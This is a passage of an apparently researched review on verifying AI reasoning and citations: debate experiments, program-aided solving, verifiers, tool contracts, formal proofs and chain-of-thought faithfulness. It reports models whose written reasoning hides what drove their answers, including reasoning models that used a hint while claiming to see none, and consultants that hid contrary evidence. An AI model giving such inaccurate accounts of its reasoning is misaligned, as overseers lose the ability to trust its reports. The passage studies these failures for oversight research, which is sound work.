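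Citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 80% across the systems. Deep research agents could cite thoroughly and were less overconfident than ordinary AI search, but many of their statements had no support in the sources they listed. Their answers to debatable questions remained very one-sided. The accuracy range is not a clear improvement on the 74.5% average precision of 2023, though the audits used different questions, measures and judges, so a precise trend can't be drawn from them.

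*Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested whether deep research agents' links worked, whether the linked pages were relevant, and whether they agreed with the claims that cited them. As agents searched more deeply, the factual accuracy of their citations consistently fell, while link validity and relevance stayed stable. Someone who checks only that a link opens a relevant page would miss this decline.

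### Verified quotations in debate

Both Nakano et al. and Menick et al. suggested debate as a remedy for selective quotation. In a debate, two experts argue for different answers in front of a judge who knows less than they do, so each has a reason to bring up whatever the other leaves out.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested this with difficult questions about science fiction stories. The debaters, many of them from New York University's debate team, could read the story, but the judge could not. In each turn, a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters quoted from the story. The software highlighted the quotations in yellow so the judge knew they were word for word.

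For comparison, some judges dealt with a single expert, called a consultant, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Consultants could also use highlighted quotations.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, ran similar experiments with language models as debaters and consultants. Their software marked a quotation as verified if it matched part of the story and as unverified if it didn't. They told judges to trust only verified quotations. The table shows how often judges chose the correct answer from two options.

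| Experiment | Experts | Judges | Debate (%) | Consultancy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 84 | 74 |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | 78 | 80 |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | People | 88 | 78 |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Language models | 76 | 54 |

Without any help from an expert, the human judges in the later study scored 60% and the language models 48%.

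Debate did better than consultancy in three of the four comparisons. Verification can't explain the difference, because the quotations were equally genuine in both. Human consultants showed judges more of the story, 5.8% on average compared with 3.5% in debates, but their judges made more mistakes. When the consultant argued for the wrong answer, the judge accepted that answer 40% of the time.

Michael and colleagues found that in 52% of the mistaken judgements after a consultation, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In 46% of the mistakes after a debate, the honest debater had not presented important evidence when it was needed. Each group contains only about 25 mistakes, but Khan and colleagues found the same pattern in a larger set of 161. Their dishonest consultants quoted passages that seemed to fit the wrong answer and avoided those that would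 have disproved it. A judge who asked for contrary evidence and got none couldn't tell whether the consultant was hiding it or none existed.

In another experiment directly relevant to the warning about WebGPT, they made consultants more persuasive by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and keeping the one that a model predicted the judge would like best. WebGPT and GopherCite choose their answers in much the same way. As the consultants became more persuasive, a language-model judge became less accurate, even though it was still shown which quotations were genuine. When debaters became more persuasive, the judge's accuracy rose. The experiment with consultants shows a worst case, because they were told to defend a wrong answer half of the time and WebGPT was not.

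Verification helped when Khan and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo judge debates and consultancies in which the experts could use only arguments, only quotations, or both. The model was least accurate with arguments alone and most accurate with quotations alone. Without quotations, an expert can invent a different story. But language-model judges sometimes believed unverified quotations despite their instructions.

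### What a match establishes

A match shows that the quoted words appear in the document, so the quotation was not invented or altered. It does not show whether the document is correct, whether the words mean the same thing in context, whether the claim follows from them, or whether another passage is evidence against the claim.

The debate experiments removed the first of these uncertainties by using fiction. A story determines what happens in it, so a genuine quotation from the narration is usually good evidence. A genuine quotation from a web page can still support a false answer, as GopherCite's answer about Red Bull shows. The results therefore don't show how well judges would do if each debater quoted a different unreliable source.

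*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* moved to real disputes, asking people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 to judge factual claims.

This 2025 study found that, in both groups, debate led to more accurate judgements than a single consultant did. Among judges with mainstream views, accuracy fell from 65.5% to 52.6% when the consultant disagreed with what they already believed.

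### Quotations compared with calculations

Anyone who accepts that a program represents the question must also accept its result. For example, rerunning the line that multiplies Olivia's 5 bagels by $3 will give 15, and no further information could change that.

Software can check that a quotation matches its source, but someone still has to interpret it, for example by recognising that "it gives you wings" is a slogan, or that confirming a planet is different from photographing one. Even if they interpret it correctly, a passage that nobody quoted could change the conclusion. That passage could be anywhere in the source or in another document, whereas a program's inputs are all available to inspect.

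Many questions need both code and quotations. Chen and colleagues' programs for answering questions about financial reports often failed because they used the wrong values, and rerunning a program would only repeat that mistake. A quotation attached to each number would show the checker where the number came from, but the checker would still have to decide whether it was the right figure for the right year.

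Some claims are easier to support with a program than with a quotation. Menick and colleagues give the example of the claim that fewer than 30% of Wikipedia's articles about plants contain the word "foam". No passage is likely to state this, but a program could count the articles and a checker could rerun it. The checker would still have to judge whether the program had correctly identified which articles are about plants.

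## Errors that run without complaint, and automatic checks for them

An interpreter stops only when it cannot carry out an instruction, so a program that encodes the question incorrectly often runs without an error. For example, a program that counts the wrong Wikipedia articles still prints a number.

### The returned loaves

In the bakery problem from Gao and colleagues, the model's free-text trace subtracted the 6 returned loaves instead of adding them, which gave 62 instead of 74. In PAL's style, the same reasoning would look like this:

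```
loaves_baked = 200
loaves_sold = 93 + 39
loaves_returned = 6
answer = loaves_baked - loaves_sold - loaves_returned
```

Python would run this and return 62. Changing the last minus sign to a plus gives 74. Both versions are valid Python and return a plausible number of leftover loaves, so running them doesn't show which one is right.

### Spurious programs

Anyone with an answer key can catch that mistake, because 62 is wrong. But a spurious program returns the right answer by luck, so checking the answer doesn't expose it. The term comes from research on semantic parsing, which *LINC* (Olausson, Gu and colleagues, 2023) describes as mapping fragments of natural language to symbolic representations of their meaning. Some semantic parsers learn from questions paired only with answers. In training, they try many programs and get credit for any that returns the right answer, including spurious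 ones.

Suppose a shop has 2 cakes and bakes 2 more. The programs 2 + 2 and 2 × 2 both return 4, but only the first represents the question. If the shop bakes 3 more instead, the programs become 2 + 3 and 2 × 3, which return 5 and 6. Changing a number is therefore a good way to expose a spurious program, as long as someone knows the right answer to the changed question. For GSM-Hard, a set of math questions with changed numbers, most of those answers had to come from PAL's own programs. Benchmark scores count spurious programs as successes, including the SQL programs that Cheng and colleagues found to be right for the wrong reason.

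### When the tool can answer "uncertain"

Some tools can report that the information given is insufficient. In LINC, a language model translates a set of premises and a conclusion into first-order logic, a formal language for statements about objects and their properties. The theorem prover Prover9 then works out whether the conclusion is true, false or uncertain given the premises. LINC takes a majority vote over the results from ten translations, and Olausson and colleagues also took a majority vote over ten chain-of-thought answers.

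On ProofWriter, a set of computer-generated problems with short sentences, GPT-4 scored 98.3% with LINC, 26 points higher than with chain of thought. With GPT-3.5, chain of thought did no better than guessing on problems that needed two or more steps of deduction, while LINC was almost perfect even on those that needed five. When the models wrote the logical formulas but judged the conclusion themselves instead of using the prover, their scores did not improve.

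FOLIO, whose problems experts wrote in more natural English, was harder to translate. GPT-4 scored 72.5% on it with LINC and 75.3% with chain of thought, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the two methods made very different mistakes.

LINC's translations tended to lose information. In one problem, a person who reads a book gains knowledge, and Harry read *Walden*. The model never stated that Harry is a person, so Prover9 could not conclude that he gained knowledge and returned "uncertain". In another, the model turned "Nazi German politician" into a single symbol, so the prover could not infer that the man was German.

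With chain of thought, GPT-4 made mistakes in the deductions themselves, which the theorem prover Prover9 does not do. GPT-4 wrote that there was no evidence that platypuses are reptiles, then called the statement false when it should have called it uncertain. It also concluded that a student had a certain visa because he had to meet a requirement for holders of that visa, although other people might have to meet it too.

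LINC answered "uncertain" on 57% of the problems and chain of thought on 41%. When LINC answered true or false, it was right 93% of the time, compared with 81% for chain of thought. But it identified only 60% of the conclusions that were true or false, compared with 75% for chain of thought.

When a translation leaves out a premise, the prover usually fails to find a proof rather than proving a false conclusion. This is why so many of LINC's translation errors ended in "uncertain", which at least gives a checker a reason to look again. Ordinary Python gives no such warning. A program for the bakery problem that leaves out the returned loaves still runs and returns the wrong answer, 68.

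Olausson and colleagues also counted how often the two methods failed together. At least one was wrong on 74 of the 182 problems, but both were wrong on only 21, and 16 of those were ambiguous or badly specified. A checker could therefore run both methods and compare their answers. Both were right on 108 problems and they agreed on at most 129, so a shared answer was right at least 84% of the time. That is better than either method alone, but the methods disagreed on at least 53 problems, and disagreement shows only that at least one answer is wrong. Agreement between such different methods is better evidence than a majority vote among programs that one model wrote from one prompt. Olausson and colleagues expected the errors of PAL and chain of thought to differ in the same way, but they did not test this.

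### Right answers with gaps in the reasoning

A code interpreter may also change how a model reasons around its calculations. Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025), in *From Proof to Program*, gave seven models 1,000 competition maths problems, once with an interpreter and once without. They used GPT-5 to select problems for which Python would help but not be enough.

In the table, "preferred with code" is the share of comparisons in which GPT-5 judged a model's solution with code better than the same model's solution without it. The step scores come from a smaller model trained to rate individual steps. The researchers restricted these reasoning measures to problems with correct final answers. All figures are percentages.

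| Model | Correct without code | Correct with code | Preferred with code | Step score without code | Step score with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.0 | 28.7 | 41.4 | 93.0 | 88.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.6 | 27.0 | 45.6 | 88.6 | 85.9 |
| o4-mini | 45.1 | 64.4 | 50.9 | 73.6 | 67.9 |
| GPT-5 | 67.5 | 71.9 | 44.0 | 57.5 | 50.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.3 | 25.1 | 47.3 | 65.0 | 68.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.4 | 45.7 | 45.4 | 81.5 | 78.8 |
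| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0 | 40.5 | 58.6 | 77.9 | 57.8 |

The paper's summary reports accuracy gains of up to 19.3 points and says solutions without code won up to 41.5% more often, but these figures come from different models. The accuracy gain is from o4-mini, and GPT-5 rated that model's reasoning about equally good with and without code. The 41.5% is from GPT-4.1-mini (58.6 is 41.5% more than 41.4), whose accuracy fell slightly when it had the interpreter. GPT-5 preferred the solutions with code for only two models, o4-mini and Claude Opus 4, which also gained the most accuracy.

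When the models used code, they made fewer algebra and arithmetic mistakes, but nearly all the models made more logical errors, relied on more unjustified assumptions and chose bad strategies more often. A smaller share of their solutions had no errors.

A solution by Gemini 2.5 Flash is an example of what Fatahi Bayat and colleagues object to. The problem asks for every set of six consecutive positive integers that can be split into three pairs so that the products of two pairs add up to the product of the third. The model worked through a few cases by algebra, then used a script to search the rest up to a limit. The script found three sets, whose smallest numbers are 1, 2 and 6, and the model wrote that this "strongly suggests these are the only solutions". The answer is correct, but the search alone could not rule out a solution beyond its limit.

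One more line of algebra would have completed the proof. If the smallest number is n, the two products on one side add up to at least 2n² + 6n + 2, while the product on the other side is at most n² + 9n + 20. These can be equal only if n is 6 or less, and the script had already checked those cases. The model left out this algebra, which Python could not supply, but its search was a valid part of a proof.

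### How GPT-5 judged the reasoning

GPT-5 received the two solutions in random order and scored the severity of each one's errors from 0 to 5 in four categories, which were logic, assumptions, creativity (the choice of strategy) and calculation. The solution with the lower average won. Calculation counts for only a quarter of the score, so a solution that replaces unreliable arithmetic with an unexplained search can easily lose. This weighting is reasonable if the aim is a proof, but someone who only needs a reliable number might weight the categories differently.

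In another measure, GPT-5 counted the steps of a reference solution that were missing from the model's solution. On average, 48.8% were missing with code and 46.2% without. The share rose in all seven models, but the increase is small compared with the share already missing without code. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues acknowledge that the measure also penalises valid solutions that take a different route.

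Two of the researchers labelled 40 problems by hand, and both agreed with 76.2% of GPT-5's judgements that a problem was suitable for the study. They also examined the ten solutions from each model that looked most suspicious on the automatic measures, 70 in total, all with correct answers. Code had replaced necessary reasoning in 54.3% of these, so nearly half were false alarms.

Reasoning scores generally got worse as the number of tool calls rose. Heavy use of code might harm reasoning, but harder problems probably need more calls and are harder to explain well. Claude Opus 4 doesn't fit the first explanation, since it used code on 99.8% of the problems. The study gives good evidence that models sometimes submit a search where a proof is needed, but weaker evidence of how often they do.

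Training does seem to help with this problem. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on pairs of solutions with the same results, teaching it to favour the one that used code to support its reasoning rather than replace it. GPT-5 preferred the trained model's solutions 58.2% of the time, and accuracy rose from 27.0% to 27.6%. When they instead told the model to treat code results as hints, GPT-5 preferred its solutions 52.7% of the time, and accuracy fell to 25.1%. Both methods lowered the step score from 85.9% to about 83%.

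### Error messages and tests

The easiest automatic check is to run the code. In LINC, 13% of GPT-4's translations contained syntax errors, as did 38% of those by StarCoder+, a much smaller open model. Often the model had used the same symbol in incompatible ways, such as for both a thing and a property. Prover9 rejected these translations, so they could not affect the vote.

A model that can read an error message can also try to fix the code. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Challenging Math Word Problems Using GPT-4 Code Interpreter with Code-based Self-Verification*, studied a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had connected to Python. This version writes code in short pieces, reads each output, and revises its solution if the code fails or the result looks unreasonable. On MATH, a set of competition problems, using a single block of code raised accuracy by 6.9 points over using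 no code. Accuracy rose further, to 69.7%, when the model could run code any number of times. The second gain may come partly from fixing errors and partly from writing shorter pieces of code with reasoning in between.

Fixing a program until it runs does not make it a more accurate translation of the question. The bakery program runs the first time, so no error prompts a repair, and its wrong answer, 62 loaves, looks reasonable.

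Tests can catch some of the errors that produce no message. A test runs the program on an input for which someone knows what should happen. In the bakery example, a test might require the answer to rise when `loaves_returned` changes from 6 to 7. The correct program passes because its answer rises from 74 to 75, while the faulty one fails because its answer falls from 62 to 61.

But whoever writes this test must know that returned loaves add to the stock. A model that misread the sentence would probably write a test that requires the answer to fall, and the faulty program would pass. Tests are most useful when their author understands the task independently of the program. Writing them is worthwhile in ordinary software development because people run the same program many times. For a single word problem, writing a good test takes about as much understanding as solving the problem.

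### LEVER and code-based self-verification

A learned verifier can check programs without hand-written tests. *Iterative Self-Training for Code Generation via Reinforced Re-Ranking* (2025) describes LEVER, a method that Ni, Iyer and colleagues published in 2023. A language model writes several programs for a question, and the system runs them all. A second model, the verifier, uses the question, each program and its result to rank the programs by how likely they are to be correct.

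Unlike an interpreter, the verifier has access to the question, so it could learn that a program that subtracts returned goods is suspicious. It could also reject a result of the wrong kind, such as a date in answer to a question about a price. Its ranking is still a prediction. If its training labels come from comparing results with an answer key, they will mark spurious programs as correct, and the verifier may learn to accept them.

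Zhou and colleagues prompted the model to solve each problem with code and then verify its answer with more code. The model labelled the answer true, false or uncertain, and normally revised its solution after "false". This raised accuracy on MATH from 69.7% to 73.5%. When the model verified its answers in ordinary language instead, accuracy was 69.3%.

The effect varied a lot by subject. In number theory, accuracy rose from 77.2% to 85.6%, probably because a program can often test a proposed answer directly. In geometry, it rose only from 53.4% to 54.0%. Zhou and colleagues suggest that geometry problems often require understanding a diagram.

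The model's verdict on an answer is useful to a checker who has no answer key. About 96% of the answers the model marked "true" were correct, compared with about 74% of all answers. Some of this difference may arise because easy problems are also easy to verify.

Self-verification can still fail when the model reuses its misreading, because putting an answer back into the equations catches mistakes in solving them but not in setting them up. For example, the model could check the answer of 62 by adding everything back, which gives 62 + 93 + 39 + 6 = 200, the number of loaves baked. It would then mark its wrong answer "true".

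Zhou and colleagues also used the verdicts to improve majority voting. The score of a candidate answer a is

Score(a) = w_T · n_T(a) + w_U · n_U(a) + w_F · n_F(a)

where n_T(a), n_U(a) and n_F(a) are the numbers of solutions that gave the answer a with the verdicts true, uncertain and false. The weights w_T, w_U and w_F normally decrease in that order. With weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.2, for example, two solutions that answer 74 with the verdict "true" score 2. Three that answer 62 with the verdict "uncertain" score 1.5, so 74 wins although it has fewer votes. With 16 solutions per problem, this method reached 84.3% on MATH. It did better than an ordinary vote whenever "true" had the highest weight and "uncertain" counted at least as much as "false".

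These results are for a 2023 model, and newer models solve most MATH problems without the extra check. But checking an answer against equations the model wrote itself has the same limits for any model.

### Contracts on tool calls

A contract states what must hold before and after a tool call. The idea comes from Hoare logic, a system from 1969 for reasoning about computer programs, which writes a contract as

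{P} t {Q}

*ToolGate* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives each tool a precondition and a postcondition. The system keeps a list of trusted facts, each with a name, a value and a type, and the model can choose a tool only if those facts satisfy the tool's precondition. After the call, the system checks the result against the postcondition, which can specify the result's format, type and permitted range. If the result fails, the system discards it and leaves the list of facts unchanged.

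A contract for a currency converter might require an amount and two currency codes before the call, and a positive number after it. This would stop a call with no amount, like the empty calls GPT-5 made when its tool descriptions lacked information about parameters. It would also reject an error page returned in place of a number. But if the user meant Australian dollars and the model entered the code for US dollars, the call would satisfy both conditions and ToolGate would add the wrong amount to its trusted facts. ToolGate's claim to keep invalid and hallucinated results out of those facts therefore holds only for results that break a written rule.

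With GPT-5.2, ToolGate completed 85.5%, 93.0% and 91.8% of tasks in the three parts of ToolBench, a large collection of tasks that use software services. ReAct completed 63.5%, 65.0% and 58.3%. The difference can't be attributed to contracts alone, because ToolGate also has its own method for finding and ranking tools. ToolChain*, a stronger planning method, came within about three points of ToolGate on each part.

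On MCP-Universe, which uses more realistic tools, ToolGate succeeded on 45.5% of the tasks that involve managing code repositories, compared with 39.4% for ToolChain* and 24.2% for ReAct. These scores are all multiples of one thirty-third, so ToolGate probably completed two more tasks than ToolChain*. ToolGate still failed more than half of the tasks, even though every result it accepted had met its contract.

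### Recomputing the recorded results

If a tool is deterministic, meaning it always gives the same output for the same input, a checker can rerun each call and compare the result with the observation in the trace. Dixit and colleagues used this check to measure consistency for ARCHER, their method for training small models to use a calculator. On GSM8K, Falcon-H1R-7B had a consistency score of 0.84 after learning to imitate example traces, and 0.93 after reinforcement learning.

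ARCHER's consistency score can fall short of perfect even though its software inserts the calculator's results itself, because malformed calls that cannot run also count against consistency. The model's ability to write valid calls may therefore have improved more than how accurately the record shows the calculator's results.

Recomputing the results would expose a model that made up an observation, for example by writing "15" where the calculator had returned 16. It would not reveal that the model had entered the wrong numbers or ignored a correct result. Dixit and colleagues give the same warning about their traces and recommend independently verifying the outputs when the stakes are high.

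The method also works less well for searches. A web page may change between the original search and the check, so a different result does not prove that the record was false. Checking the record later would require a saved copy of the page.

### Restating the problem in a formal language

A more ambitious approach is to write the whole problem in a language that allows software to check every step of the solution. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Theorem Proving*, do this with Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs. They express a problem as the claim that an answer with the required properties exists:

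for all v₁, …, vₙ that satisfy the hypotheses φ, there exists an a such that ψ(a)

The variables v₁ to vₙ are the given quantities, a is the unknown, and ψ is the condition the answer must satisfy. The model must supply a value for a and prove ψ(a) step by step. If Lean accepts the proof, the value satisfies the formal problem. If a problem has several answers, the statement can require all of them. Gemini's search for six consecutive integers would not pass as a solution in this form, because the proof would also have to cover every n above the script's limit.

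A formally valid answer can still be useless. A system asked to calculate the limit of 2/n as n grows could answer "the limit of 2/n as n grows" and prove that this is correct. Liu and colleagues therefore also test whether Lean can show, using only restricted automatic methods, that the answer equals a reference answer. This test works only where a reference answer exists, but it agreed almost perfectly with human judgement, scoring 0.97 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the level of chance.

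Requiring this guarantee reduced the number of problems solved. The best system solved 23.8% of formalized MATH problems and 0.3% of problems from the Putnam, a difficult competition for undergraduates. When the researchers supplied the answers and asked only for proofs, the best results were 47.6% and 1.5%. The provers they tested were small and are now old, so current systems would probably do much better.

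Stronger provers would not remove the translation problem. If the bakery problem is formalized as 200 − 93 − 39 − 6, Lean will accept a proof that the answer is 62. *CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tests translation directly with 161 programming tasks. The model must first write a formal specification of what the program should do, which has to match a hidden reference specification. It must then write the program and prove that it meets the specification. All the methods tested, using leading models of the time, struggled to complete both parts. Outside a benchmark, there is no reference specification, so someone has to read the model's version and decide whether it matches what they meant.

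### Automatic verifiers for free-text steps

Free text cannot be run, so automatic checks of it depend on another model's judgement. A process reward model is a learned verifier that scores a solution step by step. It reads the question along with the steps, so, unlike an interpreter, it could detect that the bakery solution wrongly subtracts the returned loaves.

The step scores in Fatahi Bayat and colleagues' study come from such a verifier, a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Math trained on about 800,000 labelled steps. The scores covered only solutions with correct answers. When the models worked without code, GPT-4.1-mini scored 93.0% and GPT-5 scored 57.5%, although GPT-5 solved more than twice as many problems. GPT-5's extra successes were probably on harder problems with longer solutions, but it is hard to believe its reasoning was so much worse. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues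 cite research finding that similar verifiers mistake fluent writing for correct reasoning and handle long solutions badly when a model corrects itself partway through.

The verifier's step scores and GPT-5's comparisons also conflicted on whether code had made the reasoning better or worse. For Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 favored the solutions with code, but their step score was 20 points lower. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-5 favored the solutions without code, but the step score was higher with code. The two methods measure slightly different things, since GPT-5 compares whole solutions. Still, for three of the seven models, if o4-mini's near tie counts as a preference, a checker's conclusion about code would depend on which method they used.

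Fatahi Bayat and colleagues tested the verifier's stability by randomly deleting steps from pairs of solutions it had accepted. It gave both solutions in a pair the same verdict 89% of the time after they removed 5% of the steps, and 81% of the time after they removed 20%. This supports using the verifier to compare solutions, but it doesn't show whether the verifier detected the gaps, because the verdicts would also match if it still accepted both solutions.

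Checking arithmetic by reading it is a poor use of such a model. Ought's grader gave an uncertain verdict on 12 × 8 = 96, and verifying solutions in words did not improve the results of Zhou and colleagues' model. A checker could instead leave the calculations to an interpreter and use a learned verifier only to judge whether each line of the program matches the question. Deciding how far to trust the verifier would require measuring how often it catches a wrong line, such as the one that subtracts `loaves_returned`. The step scores for GPT-5 and the other models don't measure this, because they come only from solutions with the right answer.

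## Whether the answer comes from the recorded steps

A trace can pass all of these checks even if the model reached its answer some other way. This hardly matters when the steps form a complete proof, because the proof establishes the answer however the model reached it. But in many traces the model weighs evidence or leaves gaps, and approving those steps gives little reason to accept the answer unless the answer depended on them. Researchers call a trace faithful if it accurately represents how the model arrived at its answer.

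### Free-text traces and what they leave out

Turpin and colleagues (2023) showed that a chain of thought can omit what determined the answer. They gave models prompts whose worked examples were biased toward a particular answer. According to *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023), the models' answers followed the bias, but their chains of thought gave other reasons and never mentioned the examples. *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024) adds that a bias toward wrong answers could significantly lower accuracy, and that the models often wrote reasoning to justify those answers.

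Lanham and colleagues used prompts with no built-in bias. They had a 175-billion-parameter model write 100 chains of thought for each question in eight multiple-choice tasks, then altered the chains to see whether the answer changed. In one test, they cut the chain off after each sentence and asked for an answer. In another, they put a mistake into one sentence and had the model continue from there.

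The table gives results for five of the tasks. The first two columns of figures show how often the answer changed, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over the places where the team cut the chain or added the mistake. The accuracy figures are percentages.

| Task | Chain cut short | Mistake added | Accuracy without chain | Accuracy with chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28 | 43 |
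| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42 | 43 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68 | 71 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71 | 66 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96 | 96 |

In one AQuA question, 30% of an imaginary population own a TV, and 24% of those owners have at least four TVs. The model multiplied the two figures and correctly answered that 7.2% of the whole population have at least four. When researchers changed 24% to 20% in the model's reasoning chain, it calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%, so the chain clearly affected that answer. On ARC Easy, the model gave nearly the same answers whatever happened to the chain. Such reasoning is post-hoc, meaning that the model writes it after the conclusion is settled.

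The accuracy gained from reasoning chains was a poor guide to how much the answers relied on them. Chains raised the LogiQA score by only one point, but answers depended on them more in LogiQA than in any other task except AQuA.

Two further tests checked whether the text concealed some of the model's computation. Replacing the chain with a row of dots did not raise accuracy, so the model was not simply benefiting from extra computation. Accuracy stayed about the same when a language model reworded the chain, so the benefit did not come from information hidden in the exact wording.

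On seven of the eight tasks, writing a chain changed the answer less often for the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, than for a 13-billion-parameter one. On addition problems, the chain had less effect as the models got bigger and the sums got easier. Lanham and colleagues suggest that a model that can already predict the answer has little need for the chain. If so, the chain is most informative on problems that are hard for the model.

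*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) applied the same two tests to a method close to Ought's factored cognition, in which the model answers subquestions separately. When the recorded steps contained a mistake, the model changed its answer most often under this method and least often with an ordinary chain of thought.

All these tests measure whether the text affects the answer. A chain can pass them and still leave out something else that influenced the answer, such as the biased examples in Turpin and colleagues' prompts.

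Newer reasoning models, which are trained to think at length before they answer, also leave things out of their written reasoning. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes research in which such models used a hint in the prompt while writing "I don't see any hints in this question". *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning a hint. That is reasonable when the chain only omits the hint, since a true account need not be complete, but the argument does not apply when the chain falsely denies seeing one.

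For *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), two experts judged whether each of more than 1,000 chains of thought from four models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, was faithful. They labelled the chain unfaithful for 185 of 790 correct answers (23%) and 204 of 393 wrong ones (52%). Nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly, so the experts relied on visible signs, most often a skipped step. A skipped step makes a chain harder to check, but it doesn't prove that the answer came from somewhere else. A chain without visible flaws may also be post-hoc. The true shares of unfaithful chains could therefore be higher or lower than the experts' labels suggest.

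### Having a solver produce the answer

Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, built a system whose answers have to come from the recorded steps. To motivate the design, they show a chain of thought for a GSM8K problem that ends in the answer 0, although nothing in the reasoning mentions 0. In their system, the language model only translates the question into a program. A deterministic solver, such as a Python interpreter, then runs the program to produce the answer.

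Lyu and colleagues' method is nearly the same as the one PAL and Program of Thoughts had used two months earlier to improve accuracy. Lyu and colleagues were mainly interested in interpretability, and they used other languages as well as Python. Each program contains comments that split the question into subquestions, note which ones depend on others, and quote the supporting part of the question. For a robot in a kitchen, the model writes a goal and planning software finds the actions. For a story in which Gabrielle's daughter Dorothy has a son called Vincent, the model records the two relationships, and the solver applies a rule that a daughter's son is a grandson.

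With Codex, the method beat chain of thought on nine of ten datasets. It scored 72.3% to chain of thought's 63.3% on GSM8K, and 58.9% to 48.5% on the family relationships. The exception was StrategyQA, where it scored 63.0% to chain of thought's 72.5%. StrategyQA questions depend mostly on factual knowledge, such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" On the StrategyQA questions that only chain of thought got right, 29% of the method's errors involved syntax, probably because Codex's training data included little of the logic language Datalog.

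*Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) took the same approach to logic problems. The model describes the problem in a formal language, and one of four solvers works out the answer. If a puzzle puts a blue book to the right of a yellow one on a shelf of five, the model represents each book's position as a number from 1 to 5 and writes `blue_book > yellow_book`. The solver then finds positions that satisfy all such constraints. If the solver reports an error, the model uses the message to revise its formulas. Across five datasets, Logic-LM improved on chain of thought by an average of 18.4%.

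### What the guarantee covers

In Lyu and colleagues' system, the answer is whatever the solver returns for the recorded program, and the model cannot change it afterwards.

This holds even when the answer is wrong. The bakery program that subtracts the returned loaves does produce 62, so it is a faithful explanation of that answer. A checker who finds the misplaced minus sign has found the cause of the error. In a free-text trace, the same mistake might have had no effect on the answer. Pan and colleagues describe their reasoning as faithful "as long as the problem formulation is correct", but this combines faithfulness with correctness. The formulation must be correct for the answer to be right, but the answer comes from the formulas either way.

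The guarantee does not cover the translation because the solver plays no part in it. The model still writes the program one token at a time, and Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that this stage is "still opaque". The model might arrive at an answer first and then write a program that returns it. At the extreme, the program could be the single line `answer = 8`, and the answer would still come from running it. Lanham and colleagues accept that the program directly produces the answer in methods like this one, but warn that some forms of post-hoc reasoning may still occur.

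A program that just states its answer is easier to spot than one that relies on convenient facts the model supplied. To decide whether a pear would sink in water, Lyu and colleagues' system has the model supply the densities of a pear and of water, and the solver only compares them. In another example, the system correctly answers that Karachi was part of Alexander the Great's success, but it records as a fact that Pakistan includes Afghanistan and India.

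Lyu and colleagues asked crowdworkers to check programs that had led to correct answers. The workers judged more than 90% of them fully correct in the maths, robot and sports tasks, but only 66.7% on StrategyQA. StrategyQA questions have only two possible answers, so a bad program will often be right by chance. The workers also made mistakes on the family relationships task, where every program they marked wrong turned out to be correct.

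As in PAL, the comments do not affect the result, so nothing guarantees that they describe how the answer was produced. This matters most for readers who cannot program, who may rely entirely on the comments.

Later solver systems have the same gap. *Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning* (2026) starts from an idealised case in which the model translates without error, then adds a more flexible form of reasoning for cases where it makes errors.

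### When the model writes the answer after the tool runs

PAL returns the program's output directly, whereas in a ReAct loop the model reads the output and then writes the answer. If q is the question, p the program and S(p) the result of running it, the two designs are

answer = S(p) and answer = M(q, p, S(p))

where M is the language model. Only S(p) has the guarantee. In the other design, the model has the question and everything it has written so far, so it can answer from those and disregard the result.

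In some systems, a language model may turn a tool's output into the final answer. When Logic-LM's solver returns "convertible: 1, tractor: 2, minivan: 3", the system must convert this into the sentence "the convertible is the oldest". It uses fixed rules for simple cases and a language model for harder ones. When it uses a language model, the final answer is not guaranteed to follow from the solver's output. The same is true when Program of Thoughts calculates 2.05 hours and the model then picks the matching time from a list.

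In most current agents, the model writes the answer, because the tasks involve several tools and require a reply in ordinary language. For these systems, only experiments can show how closely the answer follows the recorded steps.

### Editing the steps

Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, tested 12 open models with 1.7 to 235 billion parameters. They chose tasks in which a fixed rule turns the recorded steps into the answer, so any edit to the steps implies exactly one new answer.

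| Benchmark | Task | Recorded steps | Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | Grade a chemistry answer | True/false checklist | Flip an item |
| AVeriTeC | Check a claim | Yes/no answers to subquestions | Flip answers |
| TabFact | Check a statement about a table | A query | Change a column or operator |
| CRUXEval | Predict a function's output | Value of each variable, line by line | Change a value |

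In a CRUXEval example, the function adds 1 to its input and doubles the result. For an input of 3, the model records y = 4 and answers 8. Researchers then change the recorded value to y = 7 and have the model continue from there. If the model uses the record, it should now answer 14.

When the model's own steps were wrong, the team replaced them with correct ones and checked whether the answer changed to match.

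Somov and colleagues calculate two scores:

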